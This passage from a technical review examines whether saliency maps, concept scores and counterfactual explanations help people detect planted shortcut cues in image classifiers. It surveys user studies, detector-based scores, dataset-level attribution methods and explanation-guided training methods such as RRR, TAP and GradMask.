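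Adebayo and colleagues conclude that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any method, and that informed participants rejected it only with TCAV. Both conclusions match the table if "reject" means a median of 2 or lower. But in 2020 the team described medians of 2, 2 and 3 as a failure to reject a spurious model convincingly, so a median of 2 is weak evidence that TCAV succeeded.

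The uninformed participants also did better than this conclusion suggests. Without an explanation, they rated both models 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still rated the normal model 4 but lowered the spurious model to 3. Those explanations seem to have made them more cautious about the spurious model. With influence functions, they rated both models 3, so that method didn't help them tell the models apart.

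TCAV users rated the spurious model one point below the normal model, whether or not they knew about possible shortcuts. Knowing lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the models apart. The gap was also one point for SmoothGrad users, informed or not.

Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. If 13 of 25 people answer 3 and the other 12 answer 2, the median is 3, but it drops to 2 if one person changes their answer from 3 to 2. A one-point difference in medians can therefore reflect a large shift in opinion or almost none.

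Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one (4 versus 3), so the warning didn't help them. They may have rated it higher because a shortcut can make a classifier look more reliable on images that contain the cue.

### Who took part, and what did they see?

The study's motivating example is an engineer, but most of the participants did not work in machine learning.

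| Background in machine learning | Participants |
|---|---|
| Researcher | 30 |
| Practitioner | 21 |
| Major familiarity | 50 |
| Limited familiarity | 47 |
| No familiarity | 52 |

The published medians combine all five groups, so readers can't tell from them whether researchers understood a TCAV chart much better than people who had never heard of machine learning.

The paper also doesn't say whether participants saw a model that relied on the tag, the stripes or the blur. Its introduction limits TCAV's success with informed users to "visible" signals, by which it means the tag and the stripes. The study therefore provides no evidence that people can find a blur with TCAV. They probably couldn't, since TCAV's scores didn't reveal the blur on hand X-rays.

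It is also unclear whether the uninformed group's TCAV charts had a bar for the planted cue. The team's ordinary concepts for dogs included floppy ears, erect ears, head type and color. If the charts showed only concepts like these, uninformed users had little chance of identifying the cue. But if the charts also had a tall bar labeled "tag", these users were shown the cue and still gave the model a 3.

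Asking people whether they would recommend a model has a more basic problem. A person who gives a spurious model a 4 may have missed the shortcut, or may have found it and decided it didn't matter. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that participants in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. They therefore asked people directly what the network used.

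### Blue Peekies and red Stretchies

They invented two kinds of animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved toward the middle of its body, while a Stretchy has one pair moved outward. Because the animals were new to everyone, participants could become experts in a few minutes and had no prior beliefs about which features should matter.

The leg position is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so the legs don't show which animal it is between these values. The team planted a color cue in this range by making Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. The link between color and animal gradually disappeared outside this range.

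They also made the blocks mostly cubic for clear Peekies and mostly round for clear Stretchies. This second bias was easier to see but gave the network no information beyond what it could get from the legs. The background color varied from red to blue independently of the animal.

To measure reliance, they changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the network's answer flipped. The flip rate alone could be misleading, because changing the irrelevant background flipped 2.6% of the answers, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape. So they also checked whether the changes had a consistent direction, by fitting a straight line to the change in the network's score as a function of the change in the attribute. They calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains, which was 0.75 for animal color, 0.31 for shape and almost zero for the background. The network relied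 on color more than on shape, and the background affected its answers only at random.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, each with 50 images:

- **Sorted images.** A grid of ordinary pictures in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. This was the baseline, since it uses nothing but the network's output.
- **Counterfactuals.** Rows of pictures in which the same animal gradually changes until the network gives a different answer.
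- **Concepts.** Rows of example pictures with highlighted regions, which software had grouped by patterns in the network's activations.

The counterfactuals depend on an unusual network that can run backward. It turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and computes its score as $w^{\top}\varphi(x)+b$. Moving the features along the weights $w$ raises the score as directly as possible, and inverting the network turns the result back into a picture:

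$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big).$$

The score moves by exactly $\alpha\,w^{\top}w$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the network uses color, the animal in $\tilde{x}$ should change color, whereas a heatmap could only have highlighted its body.

### Color was hard to find without counterfactuals

Sixt and colleagues first ran a study with 50 people to check that the sorted images left room for improvement. Of the 43 whose answers they kept, 86% recognized that leg position mattered, 74% that shape did, and only 49% that color did.

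The main study had 240 participants, all with an academic degree. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The team excluded those who had seriously misunderstood the task, which left 192. Each participant marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
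|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal color | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background color | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

With sorted images, 42 of 71 people recognized that color mattered, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Nearly everyone recognized that shape mattered, although the network relied on it less than on color. This doesn't show that people are worse at noticing color in general, because Sixt and colleagues deliberately made the color cue hard to see by restricting it mainly to animals with ambiguous legs. If all Stretchies had been red, participants would surely have noticed.

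Many participants also expected a relevant feature to match the class in every image. One reasoned that color couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who thought this way missed the color cue, while those who thought in terms of likelihood did better. People could easily make the same mistake with a real shortcut such as the source tag on the horse pictures, which was missing from about four-fifths of them.

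Counterfactuals raised the success rate for color from 59% to 82%. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that an explanation can help people find a non-spatial cue. The team had not planned the comparison for individual attributes, but the difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The counterfactuals also caused false alarms. They shifted the background color slightly, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's color. In their written answers, 21 people mentioned this shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Across all five attributes, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images, which require no explanation method.

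Participants did much worse with the concepts than they would have by guessing. This may be partly because even the five concepts the team selected were only weakly correlated with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34). The format also made the task harder. As with heatmaps, when the software highlighted a whole animal, participants couldn't tell whether the network was using the animal's color, shape or rotation.

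TCAV names each concept, so a user who sees a high score for "tag" doesn't have to work out what a highlighted region means. The poor result for concepts here therefore doesn't contradict the better result for informed TCAV users in the 2022 study.

### When finding the shortcut is not the task

Doctors usually use a classifier to help diagnose a patient, and judge the software only secondarily, if at all. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment on whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants examined cases of respiratory failure with the help of AI predictions.

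The researchers built the shortcut into the models rather than altering the X-rays. For example, they trained one model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. It gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, another model always predicted heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.

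Clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without AI, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps did not help them recover the lost accuracy, even when the highlighted areas were clearly outside the lungs. Some clinicians may not have understood what the highlighting meant, while others may have noticed it but trusted the prediction anyway. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show which of these happened. For a cue such as bone density, the clinician would also have to realize that the network was using the bones to estimate the patient's age.

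### Different questions, different difficulty

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they asked people to do.

| Study | Participants' task | Had they been told what to look for? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Rate the importance of picture and caption | Yes, two candidates |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Decide whether to recommend a model | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Decide whether to recommend a model | Only the informed group |
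| Sixt and colleagues | Mark five attributes as relevant or irrelevant | Yes, five candidates |
| University of Michigan | Diagnose a patient | No |

The study in which people succeeded with color asked them about color by name. An engineer with an unfamiliar classifier has no list of cues to check and might never think to ask whether an animal's color matters. None of these studies asked people to name a planted non-spatial cue without prompting, so the 82% probably overestimates how often they would find one in practice.

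No user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fill this gap with a planted blur, tint or change in brightness. Several recent studies measure whether people like or understand an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. A misleading heatmap could score well on both. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants had to say which object a heatmap pointed to. This tests whether the heatmap is readable but not whether it exposes a shortcut.

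*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to the engineer's job. Its participants looked through the concepts that a classifier used and marked those that seemed irrelevant. But the instructions gave wolves in snow as an example of a shortcut, so participants knew what kind of fault to expect. For one model, they could also choose from possibly spurious concepts that the researchers had added to the list.

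People can also judge counterfactuals, the format that helped with color. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a human "teacher" sees an image next to an altered version and decides whether to use the altered one to correct the classifier. Most of the experiments replaced the human with a network trained on data without the shortcut, so they provide little evidence of how well people would do.

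## Do explanations hold evidence of the shortcut that people cannot see?

When people miss a planted cue, the explanation may contain no trace of it or a trace they can't recognize. In 2022, Cardozo and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by training a classifier, called the detector here, to judge in place of a person whether an explanation came from a spurious model or a normal one. If the detector succeeds, the two kinds of explanation must differ, even if people can't see how.

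### Units and chance levels

Cardozo and colleagues wrote their paper as a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, whose three measures score how similar two explanations are. One objection is that heatmaps, concepts and rankings of training examples each need their own similarity function, so their scores have different units. Cardozo and colleagues used structural similarity for heatmaps, the overlap between two distributions for training examples, and a negative distance for concepts. Scores of 0.6 for a ranking and −0.1 for a set of concepts therefore don't show which explanation is better.

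The other objection, the lack of a fixed chance level, applies to more than heatmaps. In a toy experiment, Cardozo and colleagues made up explanations of all three types for a task with hearts and ovals, in which one shape carried a stripe. Randomly chosen training examples scored 0.00 for a known signal, 0.92 for cause for concern and 0.93 for false alarms. With concepts, the false-alarm score was −0.50 for ideal explanations and −0.51 for random ones, so a reader can't tell from such scores whether a method works.

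### How the detector works

For each planted cue, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train 100 spurious models and 100 normal models, each from different random starting weights.
2. Use 70 models of each kind to produce explanations, and label each explanation "spurious" or "normal".
3. Train the detector to predict this label from the explanation.
4. Measure its accuracy on explanations of new images by the remaining 30 models of each kind.

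This accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. It has the same unit and the same chance level, 50%, for every type of explanation.

The name comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. For a detector that estimates the probabilities perfectly, the average error $\ell$, measured in bits, is

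$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}},\,P_{\text{normal}}).$$

Real detectors fall short of this, and their error has no upper limit, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy well above 50% on unseen models shows that the explanations differ, but if accuracy is 50%, a better detector might still find a difference.

The score worked as expected on the made-up explanations. The ideal heatmap for a spurious model highlighted the stripe or, when the shape that normally had a stripe lacked one, the place where the stripe would have been. When the other shape had no stripe, spurious and normal models had identical heatmaps, so the detector could do no better than chance. It was right 49% of the time on those images and 90% to 96% of the time on the rest. On random heatmaps, it was right 51% of the time.

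### Results for a square, a stripe and noise

The real experiment used reduced versions of two synthetic datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a simple room). The networks had to name the shape. Cardozo and colleagues linked one class to a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, or Gaussian noise across the whole image. They tuned the training to make the spurious models rely on the cue as much as possible.

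They compared Integrated Gradients, TracIn and a form of concept extraction. TracIn estimates a training example's influence from gradients saved at several points during training. The concept extraction method predicts concepts such as shape from a network's hidden activations.

The first figure in each cell of the table is the detector's accuracy on all images. The second is its accuracy on images that lack the cue and belong to classes that were never linked to it.

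| Dataset and cue | Integrated Gradients (%) | TracIn (%) | Concept extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 / 59.0 | 88.7 / 86.0 | 71.5 / 57.8 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 / 68.9 | 88.1 / 82.9 | 70.7 / 59.6 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 / 61.0 | 79.5 / 70.7 | 74.4 / 65.2 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 / 100 | 67.5 / 61.5 | 59.5 / 56.2 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 / 99.7 | 86.7 / 84.4 | 72.0 / 63.6 |
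| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 / 98.4 | 70.3 / 64.5 | 56.9 / 56.6 |

Cardozo and colleagues report a sharp drop for noise compared with the localized cues, which holds on dSprites for heatmaps and training examples. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an accuracy into a minimum divergence. For heatmaps, that minimum falls from 0.34 bits for the stripe to 0.14 bits for the noise. But concept extraction did best on noise in dSprites, and the heatmaps for 3dshapes lost only about one percentage point. The results therefore don't support a general rule that whole-image cues leave weaker traces.

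Much of the drop for dSprites heatmaps came from noisy images of the unlinked classes, where accuracy was 68%, compared with 92% for the square and 87% for the stripe. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so noise in an image also appears in a normal model's heatmap and may hide the difference. This can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy on noisy images of the linked class was still 87%.

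The detector also did well on images of the linked class without the cue, scoring 84% to 90% with heatmaps on dSprites and at least 99% on 3dshapes. A spurious model often changes its prediction when its cue is missing, and a heatmap for a different prediction looks different. The detector could therefore be picking up the prediction, which an engineer can read without any explanation. A detector trained on predictions alone would be a more demanding baseline than 50%.

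The results for images from the unlinked classes that lack the cue are more puzzling, because both kinds of model should classify these images correctly for the same reasons. Yet the second figures in the table are all above 50%, and the heatmaps for 3dshapes were almost always enough to tell which kind of model had produced them. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the cue to a person.

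The same heatmaps had cause-for-concern scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on 3dshapes, so by Adebayo and colleagues' measure they showed no sign of the shortcut. A high structural similarity can evidently hide a difference that is almost always there. The older measures' values for TracIn may be unreliable, though, because all nine are identical to three decimal places across the two datasets. This looks like a copying error, and it doesn't affect the detector's accuracies.

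### Reliance, or a trace of the training data?

The result doesn't give an auditor a way to find unknown shortcuts. For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained the detector on 140 models that they already knew to be spurious or normal. An auditor with one finished classifier has no such collection, and she can't build one without deciding which cue to plant. If she has a cue in mind, she can measure the spurious score directly.

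The detector would be much more useful if it worked on cues it had not been trained on. Engineers could then train it on a library of planted cues and apply it to a classifier whose shortcut they don't know. The published tables contain no test of this, such as training the detector on squares and stripes and testing it on noise.

It is also unclear whether the detector responds to reliance on the cue. The paper's overview of the method says the normal models come from a "clean dataset". If that dataset did not contain the cue, the two kinds of model differ in their training images as well as in their reliance on the cue. Training on noisy images could change a network's gradients on all images, including clean images of unrelated shapes. The detector might be detecting this change, which would explain why it succeeds on images where an ideal explanation contains no evidence of the shortcut.

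A control like Clark and colleagues' balanced network, which was trained on images with the watermark but did not benefit from it, would settle this. Cardozo and colleagues say at one point that their normal models learned to be invariant to the cue. This suggests that the models had some exposure to it, so their account leaves the question open.

Clark and colleagues found that watermark scores barely separated networks that had learned different things. The detector's success is consistent with this, because each score reduced a heatmap to a single number, while the detector used the whole heatmap. The detector could learn any pattern that distinguished the two groups, including a faint one spread over thousands of pixels.

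### Ranking blocks across a dataset

Pooling many heatmaps can also reveal weak patterns, even without hundreds of models. OSCAR, a 2025 method that Achara and colleagues use to compare block rankings, needs only three networks: the suspect network, one that recognizes the suspected attribute (here called the attribute network) and one trained on balanced data (the reference network).

Heatmaps were compared because looking for the attribute inside the network could turn up information the network doesn't use. A linear classifier could predict a person's gender from the activations of the hair-color network trained on biased data, with an AUROC of 98.2%. The AUROC was almost as high, at 97.2%, for the network trained on balanced data, although that network was much more accurate for the group where the biased one did worst.

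OSCAR starts from each block's median rank over the test images. It fits a straight line that predicts the suspect network's ranks from the reference network's, and keeps what the line leaves unexplained. It does the same for the attribute network. After standardizing these remainders to $z_r^{\text{suspect}}$ and $z_r^{\text{attribute}}$ for each block $r$, it computes their correlation over all $n$ blocks:

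$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z_r^{\text{suspect}}\, z_r^{\text{attribute}}.$$

Each product in the sum is one block's contribution, and the method maps the shortcut by showing these products as an image. Achara and colleagues shuffled the blocks 10,000 times to check whether a correlation could be due to chance, and resampled the test images 10,000 times to estimate the correlation's uncertainty.

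When the attribute and label were most strongly linked, the high correlations for hair color and chest X-rays were somewhat lower with another type of network, at about 0.85 and 0.79. The correlation was 0.89 for brain scans in which Alzheimer's disease was linked to sex. The way of dividing the image mattered little, as results from square grids and superpixels differed by at most 0.04 for a given network and dataset. On the hair-color photographs, the correlations stayed stable when the team retrained the networks from 100 random starting points, although individual heatmaps can change a lot with retraining.

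Taking the median rank of a block makes sense only if the block shows roughly the same thing in every image. Achara and colleagues used cropped faces, chest X-rays from a single viewing angle, and brain scans aligned to an anatomical atlas. A watermark that appears in different corners of different images would be spread over several blocks.

### Pooling by name instead of place

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, deal with moving cues by sorting heatmap scores by what a region shows. A segmentation program outlines and names parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each segment, they average the heatmap scores $A_p$ of its pixels:

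$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p\in M_i} A_p,$$

where $M_i$ is the set of pixels in segment $i$. They drop the sign only after averaging, so positive and negative scores within a segment cancel. They then rank the segments in each image and pool the results by name in a Segment Attribution Table.

For their main test, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras. They put watermarks of varying text in a random corner of some zebra pictures, and changed the share of marked zebras from one network to the next. They then tested all the networks on the same marked pictures, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

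The table clearly showed the watermark once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. After that, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap between marked and clean test pictures grew from 3.6% to 50%. At 50%, the network classified a picture as a zebra only if it had a watermark. The rank therefore revealed the shortcut early but was a poor measure of how strongly the network relied on it.

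Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables can reveal reliance on a shortcut when ordinary accuracy figures don't show it. But they compared the tables with a weak accuracy test. Only the zebras in the marked test set had watermarks, and a watermark can't improve the answer for a zebra that the network already recognizes. Putting watermarks on horses and counting how many the network then classified as zebras would probably have exposed the shortcut earlier.

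Hinns and Martens also knew what to look for. They gave the segmentation program a list of twelve parts and replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this test. The program can choose its own segments, but they didn't test whether it would find the watermark unprompted.

Another experiment used photographs of actions tied to a setting, such as climbing on rock walls and diving under water. It compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training set also included actions in other settings. The second network gave the person more weight in all three classes shown, and generally gave less to segments such as rock and water. Even so, the person ranked first in only one of the six tables.

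### Whole-image cues in blocks and segments

A Segment Attribution Table has no natural row for a color cast. If the segmentation program accepted "orange tint" as a name and outlined the whole picture, that segment's average attribution would be the area-weighted average of all the other segments, assuming they cover the picture without overlapping. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the tint could never rank above every other segment, even if the network relied only on the tint. Hinns and Martens tested only watermarks and backgrounds, which a program can outline.

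OSCAR has a related limitation because it uses only the order of the blocks. If a cue adds the same amount to every block's score, the order and the correlation stay the same. Achara and colleagues prove that no rescaling that preserves the order changes the correlation. They present this as an advantage, since it makes heatmaps with different scales comparable.

A whole-image cue could still show up if it left an uneven pattern. Integrated Gradients highlights the bright parts of the picture when applied to a detector of overall brightness. If the suspect network and the attribute network both used brightness, both would rank bright blocks higher than the reference network does, and the correlation would be positive. But the map would highlight foreheads or bones, and an engineer would have to guess that brightness was the reason.

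Achara and colleagues didn't plant a whole-image cue, and they say it is not certain that the sex cue in chest X-rays is spread out. The fluid the network has to detect also appears in different places, which could blur the map. With another type of network, the cue looked more localized on the map for the same task.

Achara and colleagues came closer in their 2026 follow-up, where they linked tumors to the medical center that supplied the tissue images, and melanoma to the collection that supplied the skin photographs. They did this by choosing which images to train on, so the exact cue is unknown, but the sources can differ in staining, color calibration, resolution and texture. The attribute networks identified the source with 91% accuracy for tissue and 99% for skin.

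For each image, they calculated how closely the suspect network's block ranking matched the attribute network's, again allowing for the reference network. They then measured what share of all the suspect network's errors fell in the 20% of images with the highest match. A random 20% of images would contain 20% of the errors on average.

| Images | Attribute linked to the label | Errors found, vision transformer | Errors found, ResNet-50 |
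|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Gender | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 27.8% | 25.1% |
| Birds pasted onto scenes | Land or water background | 29.8% | 36.7% |
| Tissue | Medical center | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Skin | Image collection | 20.7% | 18.8% |

For tissue and skin, where the cue is most likely appearance, the match did no better than chance. Poor alignment between images is unlikely to explain this, because the birds also vary in position and the method worked on the bird images.

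Achara and colleagues also weakened the suspect network's internal signals in the regions that their maps linked to the attribute. This generally narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups on face, X-ray and bird images, but not on tissue and skin images. They suggest that cues such as staining and color calibration may be hard to isolate by suppressing regions.

The heatmaps still contained evidence of a problem with these images. The 20% of images on which the suspect network's ranking agreed least with the reference network's included 54% to 55% of the errors for tissue and 35% to 44% for skin. An engineer could use this disagreement to find images that the network is likely to get wrong, but she would still have to work out that staining or color was the cause.

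## Does a heatmap that looks right show that the shortcut is gone?

Some methods try to train a network out of a shortcut by changing its heatmap. In explanation-guided training, a person marks the relevant object in each training image, and the training procedure penalizes the network when its heatmap gives weight to anything else. If heatmaps showed what a network relies on, moving the heatmap from a hospital tag to the bones would also stop the network from using the tag.

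During training, the network has to reduce the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}.$$

The first term measures wrong answers, and the second measures how far the heatmap differs from the person's marking. $\lambda$ sets how much the heatmap counts. In an early version called RRR ("right for the right reasons"), the second term adds up the squared gradients at all pixels the person considers irrelevant.

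### A clean heatmap over a working shortcut

*Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2023) tested RRR on networks that sort knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis. Each grade had its own three-letter tag in the training images, and the penalty covered the tag's exact location. The paper measured the average error in grades, first with matching tags and then with tags shuffled among the grades. It also measured what share of the tag's pixels fell among the 25% of pixels with the largest gradients. A random heatmap would score 25%.

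| Training of a VGG16 network | Tag pixels among the largest gradients | Error, matching tags | Error, shuffled tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays without tags | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Tagged X-rays, no penalty | 66% | 0.00 | 1.59 |
| Tagged X-rays, RRR | 2% | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| Tagged X-rays, TAP | 7% | 0.40 | 0.59 |

By this measure, the RRR network's heatmap was nearly as clean as that of a network trained without tags. Yet shuffling the tags more than quadrupled the RRR network's error. TAP, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, penalizes the network's internal activations at the tag's position instead of the gradients. Its heatmap put slightly more weight on the tag than RRR's did, but the network relied on the tag far less.

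RRR gave a VGG16 network an equally clean heatmap on chest X-rays with tags, and in this case the repair worked. Swapping the tags lowered the network's F-score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only from 0.936 to 0.928. An engineer could not have told from the two heatmaps which network still depended on its tags.

A toy example shows one way in which a network can satisfy the penalty without giving up the cue. Let $t$ be the tag's visibility, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and let the network's score be

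$$f(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(t-0.5)}}.$$

With $s=10$, the score rises from 0.007 to 0.993 when the tag appears, and the gradient at either end is 0.066. With $s=20$, the score rises from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1, but the gradient at either end is only 0.0009. A steeper switch therefore makes the heatmap cleaner even though the network relies on the tag slightly more.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test for this particular workaround, but they found that the RRR network still responded strongly to the tag. In the deepest layer they examined, the strongest quarter of its activations covered the whole tag, as in the network trained without a penalty. In the network trained without tags, the strongest quarter covered 2% of the tag.

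Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, likewise consider heatmaps a poor signal to optimize. Their training method also requires explanations to be robust, and they report 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods. In the toy example, a robustness requirement would help if it covered half-faded tags, where the steeper switch has a gradient of 5.

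Zhang and colleagues tested only spatial cues. Besides text tags, they planted small squares in the corners of handwritten digits and stripes at the sides of X-rays. The brightness of these marks encoded the label, but each mark was a distinct object in a known place. Their results are troubling partly because text tags are among the cues that heatmaps handle best.

### Better performance without a better heatmap

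The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) assumed at first that a network that ignores shortcuts would have a heatmap a doctor would approve of. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two hospitals. The other was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data had X-rays taken from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. The test images reversed these links.

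They compared several ways of using masks of the relevant anatomy. GradMask, like RRR, penalizes gradients outside the mask. ActDiff does not use the heatmap. It trains the network to have the same internal response to an X-ray and to a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. A simpler control trains the network only on such shuffled copies. The table gives each network's AUROC, for which guessing scores 50%, and the overlap between its gradient heatmap and the mask. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

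| Training | Hospital cue: AUROC | Hospital cue: overlap | View cue: AUROC | View cue: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 70% | 0.40 | 20% | 0.10 |
| RRR | 57% | 0.38 | 21% | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 74% | 0.57 | 49% | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 73% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 77% | 0.38 | 56% | 0.07 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 20% to 68%, while the overlap between heatmap and mask fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap there but did no better than guessing. On enlarged hearts, the heatmap of the network with the highest average AUROC matched the mask no better than the unguided network's.

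Overlap and performance did rise together on synthetic images where the cue was a small box in a corner. Viviano and colleagues suggest that in real data the cause of poor generalization "may not always be spatially defined". The direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, so part of that cue lies inside any mask drawn around the lungs. They acknowledge that their methods can't be relied on to remove cues inside the mask. They also caution that their datasets were small and that the shifts between training and testing were very large.

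### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues compared localized and whole-image cues in the same benchmark. They took gray clothing images from the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST and pasted each garment, at a random size, angle and position, onto a small color photograph. The cue was a colored square in the upper left corner, a kind of background, or a color cast over the full image. It matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, compared with 10% by chance. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and adapted ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on a large photograph collection.

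They knew each garment's outline and used it in four ways:

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Invariance | A penalty for heatmap weight outside the garment |
| Alignment | A penalty for differences between the heatmap and the garment's outline |
| Sufficiency | Practice on the garment alone, with the average color everywhere else |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers when a disk hides the garment |

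Invariance and Alignment act on the heatmap, for which the team used the plain gradient. Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training images. A fifth version combined all four.

The team checked the networks' behavior with two tests. One measures accuracy on images with shuffled cues, where the cue matches the class only 10% of the time. The other compares accuracy on the garment alone, $A_{\text{garment}}$, with accuracy on the cue alone, $A_{\text{cue}}$. The difference is the foreground preference:

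$$\Phi=A_{\text{garment}}-A_{\text{cue}}.$$

If a network recognizes 60% of garments shown without the cue and gives the linked answer for 90% of cues shown without a garment, its preference is 60 − 90 = −30 points.

Two more tests concern the heatmap. One is importance mass, the share of the heatmap's total weight that falls on the garment. It is Zhou and colleagues' attribution percentage with the garment as the region. The Invariance penalty is the share that falls outside the garment, so training with it directly optimizes importance mass, at least for the plain gradient. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that anything else has changed.

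The fidelity test asks whether the heatmap ranks pixels by their effect on the network's answer. It replaces pixels with the average color in steps of 5%, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important. Let $T_k$ be 1 if the answer is still the same after step $k$ of the first run, and 0 if it has changed. Let $B_k$ be the same for the second run. With $n$ steps, the score is

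$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(B_k-T_k),\qquad w_k=\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Big)^{3}.$$

Early steps count most. With 20 steps, the tenth has about a sixth of the weight of the first.

The heatmap penalties raised importance mass by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with shuffled cues by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised that accuracy by as much as 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in importance mass. It worked best against the square and against strongly linked backgrounds, where it also moved the foreground preference toward the garment.

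Even the 1.6 points may be an overestimate. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ and, according to their main text, kept the one with the highest accuracy on the shuffled-cue test images. Picking the best of several results on the same images used to compute the final score tends to exaggerate small gains.

The heatmap improvement was also partly specific to the explanation method used in training. Importance mass rose most reliably for the plain gradient and its relatives, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and less consistently for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), a study of text classifiers, recommends comparing methods in this way. If only heatmaps from the method used in training improve, the model may be "hacking" the penalty rather than changing what it relies on.

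Fidelity scores didn't show whether the shortcut was gone either. When the square matched the class 95% of the time, the combined objective made ResNet18 more accurate with shuffled cues and less responsive to the square. Its heatmaps also focused more on the garment, but their fidelity scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmaps shifted toward the garment more than the network's reliance did. Before the correction, a heatmap that highlighted the square could score well on fidelity because the network used the square.

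### A tint that also covers the garment

The color cast was a strong shortcut for the unguided ResNet18. As a cue's link to the class grew stronger, accuracy with shuffled cues fell, most steeply for the square and the cast. The network relied mostly on the garment when the cast's link to the class was weak, but increasingly on the cast when the link reached 95%.

Sufficiency helped less, and less consistently, against the cast than against the square. Invariance and Alignment came closer to matching it on the cast, but their gains were also small and irregular. No objective, including the combination, reliably shifted the network's reliance from the cast to the garment. The transformer showed the same general pattern, with less room for improvement. Importance mass depended mainly on the training objective and showed no simple pattern across the three cues, so an engineer could not have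 used it to tell that the cast was harder to remove.

Sufficiency performs poorly on the tint because replacing the background leaves the tint on the garment. Suppose the tint adds 0.1 to every red value in pictures of coats. After the background is replaced, the coat's pixels are still 0.1 redder. If the tint matched the class in 95% of the original images, it still matches in 95% of the masked ones, and the network can still use it. The same replacement removes the square completely.

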